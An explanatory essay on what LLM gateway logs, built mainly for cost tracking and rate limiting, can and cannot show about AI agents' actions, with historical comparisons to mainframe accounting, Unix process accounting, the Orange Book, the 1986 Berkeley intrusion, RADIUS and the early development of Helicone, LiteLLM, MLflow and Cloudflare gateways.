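# How cost tracking and rate limiting shaped the logs of LLM gateways

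## What an LLM gateway sees and what an audit record needs

An LLM gateway is a proxy between an organisation's applications and the companies that run large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It forwards each application's requests to one of these providers and returns the responses. Providers usually charge by the token, the unit of text in which models read and write, so the gateway is a natural place to count how much each team uses and what it costs, and gateways keep logs for that purpose. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or changing a database, and software carries them out. People who have to find out what an agent did are now interested in gateway logs too. Whether logs kept to track costs can help them depends on what passes through the gateway and what they need to establish.

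Organisations usually install a gateway because they use several providers, each with its own request format. Most gateways accept OpenAI's format and translate it for the others, according to *What is an AI gateway?*, a guide from Langfuse, which offers both a gateway and tracing software. An application can then switch providers by changing the model name, and if one provider has an outage, the gateway can resend the request to another. The gateway also stores the providers' keys centrally and issues its own credentials, called virtual keys, to teams and developers. Administrators can attach a rate limit to a virtual key, which caps requests or tokens over a short period such as a minute, and a budget, which caps spending over a longer one. Langfuse advises a single team with one provider and moderate traffic not to use a gateway, because it adds delay and is one more thing that can fail.

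A gateway must be able to read traffic to do this work. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that a gateway ends the application's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider, so every prompt, response and tool result is readable inside the gateway while the request lasts. In their design, a small hardware-isolated component handles the content. The part that selects accounts and does the billing receives only the caller's credential, some labels, token counts, status and latency, yet it can still charge for every request. This shows that metering needs very little of what passes through a gateway, though a design from 2026 can't explain why earlier gateways logged what they did.

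### One agent step

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent, and a customer writes that an order never arrived. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, gives refunds for lost orders as one example of what a model might do with tools, and it breaks the exchange into five steps:

1. The application sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools, with the arguments each tool takes. This request passes through the gateway.
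2. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that software run a named function. It carries an identifier, the function's name and the arguments, say order 1182 and 40 dollars. This too passes through the gateway.
3. The application runs its own code, which tells the payment processor to return the money. None of this passes through the gateway, unless the organisation routes its tool traffic through one as well, as some later products allow.
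4. The application sends the model another request, which contains the tool's output under the same identifier. The gateway forwards it.
5. The model writes a reply to the customer or makes further tool calls, and the response comes back through the gateway.

A complete record of the traffic through the gateway would include the model's proposal to issue a refund and any later report of the result, but it would not show what the application did in between. The application may have refused the call, run the refund twice after a timeout and reported it once, or paid the money and crashed before sending anything more to the model. Only the application and the payment processor have direct evidence of what happened.

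Good engineering can widen the gap. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already has. If the application knows the order number, the refund function should take no parameters and the code should supply the number. This prevents the model from getting the number wrong, but it also means that the tool call crossing the gateway doesn't show which order to refund. OpenAI also lets the developer choose the format of the tool's output, which can be structured data, an error code or plain text. If the shop's code returns only "refunded", the gateway's traffic contains no evidence of the payment beyond the application's own statement. OpenAI's interface also lets an application send only the tool's output and a reference to the earlier response, in which case no single request contains the whole step.

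Translation between formats can damage the report further. Anthropic's format has a flag for a failed tool call. OpenAI's older Chat format has no native field for it, and some translators ignore the error convention in Google's Gemini format, so a failure can arrive looking like an ordinary result. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested six configurations of five translation codebases for such losses, including LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway and library. Of 685 completed translations, 127 (18.5%) passed the checks for the target format but silently altered prompt, role or tool information that the target could have carried. The requests were synthetic, so this figure does not estimate the rate in real traffic. The losses can also change how models behave. When the failure flag disappeared, compliance in two Gemini models fell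 from 30 runs out of 30 to none. If a gateway stored only the translated request, an investigator could find a failed refund in its log with no sign that it had failed.

### The bill, the debugging trace and the audit record

The refund can leave several kinds of record, which are easy to confuse because they share fields such as the time and the name of the model. A bill shows usage and who should pay for it. The token counts of the two model requests are enough for that, and the bill is correct to the cent even if the money went to the wrong customer. The charges depend only on the text processed. OpenAI bills tool definitions as input tokens, so the shop pays for describing its refund function whether or not the model calls it, while running the refund consumes no tokens. Once the accounts department has totalled the month's requests for each team, it also has little use for the separate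 rows unless someone disputes the total.

A debugging trace helps a developer find out why an application behaved as it did. It links the steps of a run in causal order. In the shop's case, it might show that the agent fetched an outdated delivery record before it proposed the refund. According to Langfuse, gateway logs cover only what an application sent and what that cost, while a trace adds the agent's earlier steps, the documents it retrieved and its tool calls. Langfuse sells a tracing product, but the agent step described above supports the distinction. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) also describes tracing platforms as aids to debugging and monitoring, and adds that they typically cover a single application stack. A developer can often manage with a sample of runs, since important bugs tend to recur.

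When someone disputes a particular run, an audit record has to establish who did what, when, to what and with what result. It has to convince people who were not there and may have no reason to trust the operator. According to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an auditor has to determine what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The last question hardly arises in debugging, because developers seldom suspect their own traces. The paper grades protection from none, through append-only logs and logs that link entries with cryptographic hashes, up to signed records that an outsider can verify. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) traces the gap between observing a system and auditing it back through older work on tamper-evident logs. The paper identifies the new development as agents taking consequential,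 disputable actions that only human operators and cloud services took before.

### What control AU-3 requires

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides an established standard for the contents of an audit record. Its control AU-3 requires audit records to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects associated with it. Another control, AU-2, requires organisations to explain why the event types they log are adequate for investigating incidents.

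A great deal depends on which event one has in mind. Here are the six items for the shop's model request and for its refund:

| AU-3 item | The model request | The refund |
|---|---|---|
| Type | A request to a language model | A payment to a customer |
| Time | When the gateway forwarded the request | When the processor moved the money |
| Place | The provider's endpoint | The payment system |
| Source | The application that sent the request | The process that ran the refund function |
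| Outcome | The provider returned a response | The money arrived, or it did not |
| Identities | The virtual key, its owner, the model | The customer, the order, the agent, whoever authorised it |

A gateway log could fill the whole middle column, and so satisfy AU-3 for the model request, without recording the refund. Readers are most likely to misread the outcome row. NIST says outcomes include indications of success or failure and event-specific results, such as the state of the system afterwards. A success code from a model provider therefore counts as an outcome of the model request, but not of the refund.

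AU-3 does not list the arguments of a command. For conventional software that is often tolerable, because a programmer fixed in advance what the operation does and an investigator can read the code. An agent's code reveals much less about what happened. Mishra and Sharad point out that the same instruction can lead to different sequences of tools on different runs, so a tool's name does not show most of what the model decided. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows an agent calling a database but omits the query and the data returned. In their terms, the log covers the action, but nobody can recover the action from it.

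The paper also proves a small result about such omissions. Take a rule π, such as "refunds above 500 dollars need a manager's approval", and let F_π be the set of fields needed to decide it. Checking π against a record L returns comply, violate, or undecidable (⊥). If some field in F_π is missing from every step that could bear on the rule, then π(L) = ⊥. The paper calls this "not a deep result", which is fair, but it shows that more records can't make up for a missing field. A shop that logs a million refunds without their amounts still can't tell whether it kept its own rule.

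Recording arguments has a precedent. CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, a copy of the corresponding requirement in a related NIST standard, suggests that organisations may want the full text of privileged commands in their audit records. The serious objection is privacy, since a refund's arguments may include a name, an address or a complaint about a medical product. NIST warns that an audit trail which records inputs can expose personal information, and suggests limiting additional fields to what the audit explicitly needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes logging tool inputs with the sensitive fields redacted. Redaction helps only if whoever chooses what to redact can guess what a later investigator will want.

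### The chain of authority

AU-3 does call for identities, but when an agent is involved, there may be several between the person who made the request and the service that carried it out. Nian and colleagues describe a chain from user to agent to skill (an add-on package of abilities) to tool to service, sometimes with a human approval along the way. A gateway's credentials identify one link at best. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a staff post on agent identity, notes that static keys do not prove identity, because anyone who holds one can use it. The service's own logs may not identify the agent either. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that an agent's API call often appears in logs exactly as if the user had made it, and recommends credentials that name both the person and the agent.

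This resembles an older problem with shared logins, for which an enhancement to AU-3 suggests recording the individual identities behind a group account. A virtual key shared by ten developers' agents is in effect a group account. But naming the agent is still not enough, since one agent can act for two people in the same hour. Mishra and Sharad call each standing grant of authority to an agent a delegation, and argue that nobody can reconstruct delegations from logs and traces that do not record them. Their printed example doesn't show this, because its two ways of dividing six actions between two delegations, by trace and by tool, put the same three actions under the same delegation. The general argument still holds, because if the log has no field for the delegation, one can reassign any action from one delegation to the other without changing any entry. Session numbers don't solve this,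 because retries and sub-agents can spread a single delegation over many sessions. Software has to record the delegation when the action takes place.

NIST has not yet written either addition into a control for agents. In a draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to bind an agent's actions to human authorization. In October, NIST's project for adapting the catalogue to AI, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases.

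*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log tool invocations, parameters, outputs and outcomes, as well as reasoning traces that include the plans an agent rejected. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that an action record link the initiating request and the scope of permission to the tool call and the data it touched, while staying "minimal enough for privacy". A test based on AU-3's six items, plus tool arguments and the chain of authority, is less demanding than these research proposals.

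## Accounting logs used as evidence before language models

By 1980 some organisations were searching their billing records for signs of computer misuse. Mainframes were expensive and many departments shared them, so operating systems counted the processor time and storage that each job used, and the data centre charged for them. The records named a user and a time, and they were often the only history of what the machine had done, much as LLM gateway logs are now.

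### IBM's accounting records

*Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a study by the security consultancy James P. Anderson Co., describes one such arrangement in detail. The customer for the study had several IBM mainframes, and its audit reports came from System Management Facilities (SMF), the part of IBM's operating system that records jobs, file use and other events. Every day the staff collected the SMF records from all the machines into one file, produced both the accounting and audit reports from it, and then moved it to tape. They had several years of these tapes.

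The company thought these records were a poor basis for security work because they were "originally designed to support billing and other accounting functions". Its main example was file access. Some systems counted how many records a job read from and wrote to each file, while others gave only the total number of pages moved between storage and processor, without separating reads from writes. Either figure is enough for billing, but an investigator needs to tell reads from writes, especially when the file is a program. Users routinely run programs, but someone who reads or rewrites one as if it were data is very probably breaking in. The company attributed the omission directly to accounting interests, which makes its study an early statement, by people who worked with the records, of the idea that billing determines what a log leaves out.

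The study's own details complicate that idea. James P. Anderson Co. built its prototype on a time-sharing system whose accounting data had no read and write counts for individual files. Both that data and SMF's records were kept for charging, but the company noted that SMF did include those counts. It complained instead that with SMF "one is overwhelmed with data", much of it useless for security.

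Most of the audit reports also went to the customer's own data-processing staff. Some of them could open database files directly without leaving a trace in the application's log, so the people reading the reports included those most able to avoid appearing in them. Most systems didn't record failed logins, because with many users it would have taken too much of the machine's capacity. Recording them would have created a security risk too, since people mistype their passwords and a thief could use the failed attempts to guess the real ones. This concern is an early form of the privacy objection to logging an agent's tool arguments.

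The company proposed three additions. One was a program to look for unusual use. It would keep a history for each user and each set of files, covering such things as connection time, processor time and characters transmitted, and report any session in which a value fell more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. (For a normal distribution that is about one session in a hundred; the study puts it at five.) Time of day gets a simpler measure. If A_i is a user's usual number of logins in hour i, and B_i the number on the day in question, then

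score = Σ (A_i − B_i)², summed over the 24 hours.

Five users in the study's example scored 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41, and the company would have expected a report on the users who scored 107 and 41. The measure is suited to detecting the use of stolen passwords, because a thief's sessions add to the owner's. It doesn't help detect an authorised user who does something slightly wrong. The study gives the examples of printing Snoopy calendars and extracting two extra records of data, and says that statistics probably can't catch either. Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* later built on the same hypothesis, that break-ins produce abnormal patterns in audit records.

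A second program would trace a chosen user, job, file or device and print everything about it in the SMF records in chronological order, following a job from one machine to the next. In the sample printout, user JONES.J starts a job at 15:23:01, reads the file OLDF.DATA a few seconds later, and finishes at 15:26:11. An investigator would most want the line about the file, which came from IBM's access-control software, RACF. RACF wrote its own records into the SMF accounting logs.

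The study's last proposal was to give each major component of the machine its own audit trail, preferably written by a small separate computer. A user who took control of the operating system, whom the study calls "the little man who isn't there", could turn the logging off. With separate trails, an intruder would have to subvert all of them. The study notes that this would also make more work for whoever has to read the trails.

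### Unix commands without their arguments

Unix had a much smaller accounting record. The system added one entry to a file when a process ended. The *acct(5)* page of the UNIX Programmer's Manual for the 7th Edition lists every field: the first ten characters of the program's filename, the user and group numbers, the starting time, the elapsed time, two measures of processor time, average memory, disk blocks transferred, the terminal and a final byte of flags. The flags showed whether the process had run a new program since it started and whether it had ever used super-user (unrestricted administrator) privileges.

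If a user deleted a payroll file with the command `rm payroll`, the entry would show who ran `rm`, from which terminal, when, and how long it took, but not which file the user named or whether the deletion worked. Copying a secret document would leave much the same entry as copying any other file. An hour in a text editor produced a single line, and a process still running when the machine crashed produced none. The command name came from the program's filename, so a password-guessing program renamed `sort` would be recorded as `sort`.

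The Unix accounting record leaves out a command's arguments, no doubt partly because Unix kept the record for charging. Most of the fields measure something a data centre might charge for. But the super-user flag has no obvious use in a bill, so the designers seem to have had more than billing in mind. Another explanation is space. The fields come to 31 bytes, and the designers used a special number format to fit each time measurement into two bytes. A single long file path would have been bigger than the whole entry. Space is no longer a reason, but the arguments are still missing. *acct(5)* in the Linux manual describes a record that now includes the process's exit status and, in a later optional version, the IDs of the process and its parent. An investigator can therefore see whether a command reported failure and which process started it, but not what the user asked it to do.

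The US Department of Defense approached the problem from the other end. Its standard for secure computers, known as the Orange Book (1985), graded systems from D, the lowest, up to A, and required an audit trail from class C2 upwards. The system had to be able to record logins, the opening of files, the starting of programs, the deletion of objects and the actions of operators and administrators. It also had to protect the trail from modification. The difference from process accounting is easiest to see field by field:

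| | Unix process accounting, 7th Edition | Orange Book, class C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion for a record | A process ends | Someone logs in, opens or deletes a file, starts a program |
| Who | User and group numbers | The individual user |
| What | First ten characters of the program's filename | Type of event |
| To what | Not recorded | Name of the object opened or deleted |
| Result | Not recorded | Success or failure |
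| From where | Terminal | Terminal, for logins |
| Resources used | Processor time, memory, disk blocks | Not required |

The right-hand column is close to AU-3, NIST's later control on the content of audit records. A log that met AU-3 would record the deletion of the payroll file and whether it succeeded. AU-3 doesn't require quantities, so the log couldn't be used for billing. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, a companion to the Orange Book, adds that an audit log should let a reader trace activity by person or by object. Its example is a log of every time John used the system and every time anyone opened the nuclear reactor file. Process accounting can trace John's use of the system but can't show who opened the file.

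The Orange Book did not require audit records to include arguments or contents either. A C2 record would show that a clerk opened the payroll file, but not whose salary the clerk changed. That may be enough when the object is a file and the worry is disclosure, as it was for the Department of Defense. A refund record also needs the amount, which matters as much as the order.

### Seventy-five cents at Berkeley

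In August 1986, the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California found a discrepancy in the charges for its computers. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring* puts it at 75 cents. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) attributes it to a new account with no billing address. The laboratory's accounting program, written in-house, couldn't balance its books because there was nobody to charge for that account. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer, led the investigation and spent most of the following year on it.

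This is the best-known case of a billing record exposing an intruder, and it shows an advantage of such records over other logs. The intruder went on to try hundreds of computers on the internet, many of which could record failed logins, but only five sites ever contacted the laboratory about an attempted break-in. Accounts have to balance, so someone was already looking for this kind of error, whereas an unexplained login failure can stay in a file indefinitely without being investigated.

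The staff learned little from the discrepancy. An account without an address might have been a clerical error, so they removed it. Soon afterwards the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, wrote that someone from the laboratory had tried to break into one of its machines. The staff then noticed someone with a system manager's privileges trying to alter the accounting records. They concluded only then that they had an intruder, so the popular story of a spy caught by 75 cents omits these two later clues.

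To find out what the intruder was doing, the investigators attached printers and recorders to every incoming line. Once they knew which lines the intruder used, they recorded the traffic on those lines in both directions, including every keystroke. The printouts showed how the intruder had gained a system manager's powers. The mail facility in the Gnu-Emacs text editor let users move files into other people's directories and into the system's own area. The intruder used it to put a script in the system area under the name of a utility that the system ran periodically, and the system then ran the script with full privileges. Process accounting could have shown at most that some user had run the mail facility. The printouts also showed searches for words such as "nuclear" and "norad", and attempts to enter about 450 other computers, more than 30 of them successful.

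A bill for the intruder's work would also have gone to the wrong user. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Excerpt From `The Cuckoo's Egg'*, taken from Stoll's later book, the intruder breaks in through an account belonging to someone called Sventek. The intruder generally preferred stealing unused accounts to creating new ones. Virtual keys have the same weakness, because usage on a stolen key is charged to the key's owner.

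The intruder turned off accounting and audit trails wherever possible, as James P. Anderson Co. had expected of anyone who could take control of a machine. The printers were outside the computer, so even someone with full privileges couldn't see them or switch them off. Stoll lists this as an advantage, and adds that the printers didn't slow the computer down or require changes to its operating system. They amounted to a makeshift version of the separate recorders recommended in the 1980 study. Stoll also knew of researchers who were building software to spot abnormal activity, but found alarms on the stolen account names "simpler, cheaper, and perhaps more reliable".

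Billing records later proved useful again. The intruder had been reaching Berkeley through the modems of a defence contractor in McLean, Virginia, and the contractor's telephone bills listed hundreds of short calls all over the United States. By matching these calls with audit trails at other sites, the investigators found more dates and targets, and learned that the attacks had begun many months before anyone at Berkeley noticed. Printers set up after the discovery couldn't have recorded those months, but the telephone company had kept a complete list of calls for billing, where the intruder couldn't reach it. Investigators could use the list to identify which sites to contact, although it didn't show what happened on any call.

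Matching records was difficult. The clocks behind the laboratory's accounting files had drifted by several minutes, which misled the investigators. The local network had its own log of connections, but nobody knew the file format, and its clock was off by several hours. An error of a few minutes makes little difference to a monthly bill, but it matters a great deal when the order of two events on different machines is in dispute.

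The investigators finally located the intruder by monitoring particular files. They wrote fake documents about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defence programme, and set alarms to show who read them. The intruder spent more than an hour on the documents, which gave telephone technicians in Germany time to complete the trace. According to the Los Angeles Times, a West German official announced in 1989 that three people had been arrested on suspicion of selling military passwords to the Soviets.

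### Modem pools and web APIs

Internet providers in the 1990s had a problem closer to that of an LLM gateway. They had to check who was dialling into their modems and charge them for their time. *RADIUS Accounting* (Rigney, 2000) specifies the accounting part of RADIUS, a protocol for this job. The access server, which answers the modem calls, sends an accounting server a Start message when a customer connects and a Stop message when the customer disconnects. The Stop message can include the length of the session, the bytes and packets sent in each direction, and one of 18 causes of termination, such as an idle timeout or a lost connection.

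All the customer's traffic passes through the access server, but the accounting record contains only its volume. Every message must include a session identifier, a status such as Start or Stop, and the identity of the access server. The user's name is optional. The termination cause is the reason the connection ended, and doesn't describe what the customer did while it was open. Another rule is that people who receive service without authentication should not generate accounting records. This makes sense for billing, since there is no one to bill, but an investigator might most want to see those sessions.

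These records can still be good evidence of which account was using an internet address at a given time. A Start or Stop message may include the address that the provider assigned to the customer, and if it does, the address has to be the real one. If a website's log shows that a threatening message came from a certain address at 9:40 in the evening, the provider's records can show which account held that address then. The two records complement each other much as the audit trails and the telephone bills did in Stoll's case.

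Charging also makes records more dependable. The accounting server must store a message before acknowledging it, and Rigney recommends that the access server keep resending until it receives the acknowledgement. *Introduction to Accounting Management* (Aboba, Arkko and Harrington, 2000) explains that a provider charging a flat fee could in theory lose all its usage data and still bill correctly. If the fee depends on use, a lost record may mean lost revenue, so the provider has reason to archive records and protect them from tampering. Demand forecasts, by contrast, can tolerate gaps and even sampling.

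Aboba and colleagues list auditing as one purpose of accounting data and note that audits commonly rely on it. They define an audit as a check that someone followed a procedure correctly, so the auditor has to establish what that person did. A byte count can show whether an invoice is right, but not whether a user obeyed the security rules, which they say auditors also check. They add that when a proxy summarizes the original accounting messages, the recipient usually doesn't get the originals and can hardly verify the summaries. Where trust is a concern, the proxy typically forwards the original messages instead.

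These earlier accounting logs resemble those of LLM gateways, but the gateway logs did not develop from them. Any service that charges by volume has to record which account used it and how much, and keep those records from being lost. Gateway designers could have arrived at the same features without having heard of RADIUS.

Web API management is a closer precedent. In the 2000s and 2010s, many companies let outside software use their services over the web through application programming interfaces (APIs). Vendors such as Apigee and Kong sold products that sat in front of these APIs, issued a key to each developer, enforced quotas and rate limits, and wrote an access log. Kong built its LLM product on the API gateway it already sold, so its link to API management is direct. Developers who wrote LLM gateways from scratch may have borrowed keys and quotas from API management, or they may have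 just chosen the obvious way to share a paid service. The similarity alone can't show which.

A line in a web access log typically contains the time, the caller, the method and path of the request, a status code and the size of the response. It usually omits the request body, which holds most of the detail. For many web APIs the line still works as a rough audit record, because the path identifies the object and the method identifies the action. For example, `DELETE /orders/1182`, with a caller and a success code, shows who deleted which order. Nearly all requests to a language model go to the same few paths, so only the body shows whether the model was correcting someone's spelling or proposing to delete an order.

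## Token pricing and the first LLM gateways, 2020 to 2023

The body of a request to a language model also determines its price. OpenAI opened its API to selected developers in June 2020 and soon began charging by the token, which averages about three-quarters of an English word. A one-line question might cost a tiny fraction of a cent, and the summary of a long contract several cents. Both count as one request, so an ordinary API gateway that counted requests couldn't calculate the bill.

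### Paying by the token

In 2021 OpenAI charged 6 cents per thousand tokens for its largest GPT-3 model. In March 2023 it released GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.2 cents per thousand tokens, and then GPT-4 at 3 cents per thousand input tokens and 6 cents per thousand output tokens. By 2023 each response normally included a count of the tokens used.

The August 2023 README (introductory documentation) for the proxy made by LiteLLM (2023) includes a typical example. A user asks GPT-3.5 Turbo about the weather in San Francisco, and the model apologises that it has no real-time information. The response reports 16 tokens for the prompt and 41 for the answer. OpenAI had by then cut the price of input for this model to 0.15 cents per thousand tokens, so the exchange cost

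(16 × $0.0015 + 41 × $0.002) / 1000 = $0.000106,

or about a hundredth of a cent. With the same token counts, GPT-4 would have cost about 28 times as much.

Such amounts are hard to predict. A developer can cap the length of an answer but doesn't know it in advance. Conversations also cost more than they appear to, because OpenAI's chat interface did not carry earlier messages over between requests, and the application had to resend them every time. If each exchange adds 200 tokens to the input, then 20 requests contain 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 42,000 input tokens in total, even though the last and longest has only 4,000.

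OpenAI also limited how many requests and tokens a customer could send per minute. The limits applied to the customer's whole organisation, so one team's batch job could use up the allowance and cause errors in another team's product. Applications authenticated with a secret key, and a company could use the same key in all of them.

A company whose teams shared one OpenAI key couldn't easily find out how much each team had spent, because OpenAI treated them as a single customer. OpenAI returned the token counts to each application, where they were lost unless the team wrote code to save them, and someone still had to add them up. Separate keys didn't solve the problem either, because OpenAI only began reporting usage by key in January 2024. A gateway could easily track each team's spending. It identified the team from the virtual key, read the token count from the response, multiplied it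 by the price and added the result to the team's total.

The timing of the first gateways is hard to explain by cost tracking alone. The best-known ones appeared in 2023, when a thousand tokens from GPT-3.5 Turbo cost a thirtieth of what the largest GPT-3 model had cost two years earlier. Total spending may still have been rising, since far more companies were building on language models after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But these companies also had more providers to choose from, each with its own interface and outages, and their applications in production sometimes gave bad answers. The first gateways addressed these problems too, and some did so before they addressed cost.

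### Products that began with logging

Helicone was one of the earliest LLM gateways. Its code repository dates from 31 January 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, and the product launched about two months later. The launch post was titled "Open-source logging for OpenAI", according to PulseAugur's news listing, *Helicone.ai launches open-source logging for OpenAI applications*. In *Show HN*, Helicone's founders, Justin and Cole (2025), recalled that they first focused on helping developers see what their applications were doing. By changing one line of code, a team could trace requests and responses, track token usage and debug problems in production.

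An early README for Helicone lists logging of all OpenAI requests first among its features, caching, rate limits and retries second, and cost and latency tracking third. It also includes the line "every log is a playground", meaning that a developer could open a logged request, change the prompt and try again. Editing a logged prompt requires its text, so Helicone must have stored payloads as part of its basic service.

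The sample in Helicone's README is an ordinary text completion request that includes the user's email address, a conversation number, and a limit of 100 requests per user in each time window. Helicone offered these labels for breaking down costs and delays, but a developer could also use them to find the conversation a customer was complaining about. Because the application supplied the labels, a log entry with a user's address showed only that the application had attributed the request to that user.

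Descriptions of Helicone differ in how much they emphasise cost. LangChain's *Helicone*, a page from the documentation of a popular library for building LLM applications, introduced it as a proxy that provides insights into "your spend, latency and usage", without mentioning debugging. Both kinds of description are accurate, and I would not expect a small start-up to have kept cost tracking and debugging separate.

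Logging alone doesn't require a proxy. A commenter on Hacker News (2025) asked Helicone's founders why more of their competitors didn't use one, and had applications send their logs separately instead. With separate logging, an outage at the logging company doesn't have to interrupt the application. But a tool that only receives logs can't answer a repeated question from a cache, resend a failed request or refuse one that exceeds a limit. Helicone did all three, which explains better than logging does why it sat between the application and OpenAI.

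Langfuse, which went through the start-up programme Y Combinator in the same group as Helicone, began as a debugging tool rather than a gateway. According to its launch post, *product analytics for LLM apps*, the tool worked on data sent to it. Developers could inspect each run in a nested view of "chains, agents and tool usage" and use customers' feedback to find the causes of bad answers. Y Combinator's announcement, which Langfuse reproduced, lists cost as one of three things to analyse, along with quality and latency. Langfuse's original product shows that a company could sell a record of tool use in 2023 if it collected data from inside the application.

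Portkey, another 2023 start-up, combined a gateway with request logs and prompt management tools, so it was more like Helicone than like the products that began by managing keys or quotas.

### Keys and limits before usage records

In June 2023 the data-processing company Databricks announced that the next version of MLflow, the open-source system it had created for managing machine-learning projects, would include an AI Gateway (Databricks, 2023). An organisation's administrators could keep its providers' credentials in one place and give each team a "route", a named address that led to a particular model. Developers could change the model behind a route to reduce cost or improve quality. Databricks said it would later add caching, and rate limiting "to manage costs".

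When MLflow released its gateway in July, the release notes described it as a standard interface with secure, central management of credentials. The early documentation calls central key management a major advantage because it keeps keys out of code and out of the hands of individual users. Cost appears mainly in a warning that the gateway gives direct access to billed services, so administrators should restrict who can reach it. In the documentation's example, three routes share a single OpenAI key. An example response includes 13 input tokens, 15 output tokens, the model and the route type, so the gateway gave callers the numbers needed for cost tracking.

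In August, MLflow's developers published a proposal for limits on its gateway. They considered limits urgent because a single mistake could exhaust a project's budget, for example if someone accidentally ran a database query that calls a language model once per row on an enormous table. They left usage tracking and reporting, which would record who was responsible for the spending, for a separate proposal, and wrote that they were still investigating what it would require.

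The developers proposed limiting requests per minute on each route. A data scientist can estimate the number of requests from the number of rows, whereas token counts vary, and many open-source models didn't report them at all. A limit that resets every minute also seldom locks anyone out for long, because applications commonly keep retrying for up to a minute. The proposal's example is a limit of 200 requests a minute to GPT-3.5, which would cost at most about $2 a minute. At that rate, a full day could cost about $2,880. Such a limit gives an administrator time to notice a runaway job but doesn't usefully cap the monthly bill. The developers listed monthly budgets among the features that might matter later.

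The gateway can enforce the limit without a log, because it only has to count the requests on each route in the current minute and can then discard the count. Databricks was able to store more. Its Model Serving product, also covered in the June announcement, ran models for customers and automatically saved all requests and responses in tables.

### How LiteLLM came to track spending

LiteLLM, now closely associated with spend tracking, began as a package for calling OpenAI, Azure, Cohere and Anthropic in the same way. The first README from LiteLLM (2023), dated 26 July, describes a package of about 100 lines and doesn't mention cost. The stated reason for building it was that the code for managing and translating calls between providers had become extremely complicated.

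In *An open-source library to simplify LLM completion + embedding calls*, Ishaan, one of LiteLLM's maintainers, describes working on a chatbot that used several providers. Calls to Azure sometimes failed, so the team added fallbacks that tried Cohere and then OpenAI. Every provider needed its own special cases, which made the code very hard to debug. LiteLLM put the special cases in one package. According to its early page on the Python package index, it also converted the providers' different errors into OpenAI's error types. By LiteLLM's public launch on 9 August, Product Hunt's *liteLLM* (2023) listed "Logging and Error Tracking for all models" among the package's features.

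Spending became more prominent once LiteLLM offered a proxy. A library runs inside one application, whose developers already know whose requests they are paying for. Several applications and teams can share a proxy, so the costs have to be divided among them. The August README for the proxy listed token usage and spending per model as a feature. Its roadmap included spending controls for each project, rate limits for each user, and a database to match keys with project names. According to the same README, the proxy could already send requests, responses and errors to outside services, including Helicone, so LiteLLM supported payload logging before it could assign costs to projects.

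The proxy's own cost log followed in October. LiteLLM's *(feat) add cost tracking to proxy server*, a code change, includes a log file with four entries from 9 October. Each gives a time, a model name and a cost. The first reads 14:46:28, GPT-3.5 Turbo, $0.000061. The entries contain no prompt or response. They also have no key, user or request identifier, so they don't show whom to charge.

Two of the four costs are zero. The code calculated the cost before checking whether the response was still streaming, so these may have been streamed responses that had not yet fully arrived. If the calculation failed, the code ignored the error and made no entry. LiteLLM's first cost log had none of RADIUS's protection against lost records, which suggests that the developers wanted a rough idea of spending and weren't yet thinking of records that someone might dispute.

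On 12 October LiteLLM added a file for each day's total cost and number of requests. *(feat) proxy server*, a change that a LiteLLM listing dates to 23 November, added a spending column to the table of keys that the gateway issued. Such a column can hold the running total for each key that a budget requires. At that point the function that created keys accepted an expiry time, a list of permitted models and some settings, but not the name of a person or team.

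A later LiteLLM README introduced the proxy with "Track spend across multiple projects/people". LiteLLM's *Update README.md* then added virtual keys and budgets, with an example in which the administrator labels a key with an email address and the team name "core-infra". By December, the LiteLLM README listed the proxy's functions as calling more than 100 models, balancing load between them, and using virtual keys for authentication and spend tracking. In early 2024, a LiteLLM release added a spend table that included messages and responses as well as costs.

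Spend tracking became one of the main reasons to use LiteLLM's proxy within about five months of July 2023, although LiteLLM was not originally built for billing. The project also kept its first purpose. The later README opens with spending but still ends with the original complaint about complicated code.

### Cloudflare and the established API products

Cloudflare, which runs a global network that speeds up and protects websites, launched its AI Gateway in September 2023. Cloudflare's *Announcing AI Gateway* presents the product as a way to make AI applications more observable, reliable and scalable. Developers changed the address they sent requests to and kept using their own provider keys. The gateway logged requests and reported the number of requests and users, the cost of running the application, and how long requests took. Cloudflare said these figures were "surprisingly difficult"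 to get, though they seemed like basic ones for a provider to supply.

This is the clearest statement in the launch texts of the gap that OpenAI's billing left. Cloudflare also wrote that developers often complained about the cost of AI applications, and that individual calls could be unpredictably expensive. It offered rate limits, and caching so that developers need not pay again for a repeated question. In its press release, Cloudflare (2023) connected rate limiting with malicious users and heavy traffic as well as cost. Fallbacks also served more than one purpose, since a developer could switch providers during an outage or when one provider's bill was getting too high.

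Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, gave SiliconANGLE (2023) a somewhat different account. He presented the gateway as a response to the many customers who had told the company that they found it difficult to understand what their AI was doing and didn't know how to optimise it. Request counts and costs help with optimisation, but they do little to explain what an AI system is doing.

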